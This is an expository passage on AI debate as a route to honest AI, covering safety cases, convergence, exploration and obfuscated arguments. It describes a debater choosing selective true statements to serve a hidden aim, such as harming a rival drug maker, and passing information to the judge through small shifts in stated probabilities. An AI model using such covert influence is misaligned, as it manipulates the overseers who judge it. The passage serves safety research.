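Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy includes obfuscated arguments among the difficulties with debate. The UK AI Security Institute has gone further by setting out what developers would need to show. In 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their sketch, debate training helps to make the system honest.

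As Elasky and colleagues summarize it, this argument requires debate to provide a reward that developers can trust, and it also depends on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments, so winning debates is not enough. Convergence means that training reaches the play the theory describes. In the Google DeepMind experiment, both players seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, without cycling. But Alice was less accurate than a model trained on correct answers, so the stable play was not the best possible.

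Exploration means that the model tries enough different behaviors for honest ones to occur and be rewarded in training. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild failure of exploration by telling Alice to give wrong answers. She soon stopped following the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and her accuracy recovered. A model that had learned to mislead people, rather than been told to, might be harder to correct, but the researchers left that test for later.

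Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when a debate reaches the right verdict, a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose the set that also serves another purpose. For example, a model defending a correct claim about a drug could pick the studies that make a rival manufacturer look worst.

In the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities, she can shift each figure slightly without losing, and the information she passes to the judge this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues proposed having her opponent look for small shifts that persist over many rounds. This makes more work for the judge and limits only this one way of influencing the judge's beliefs.
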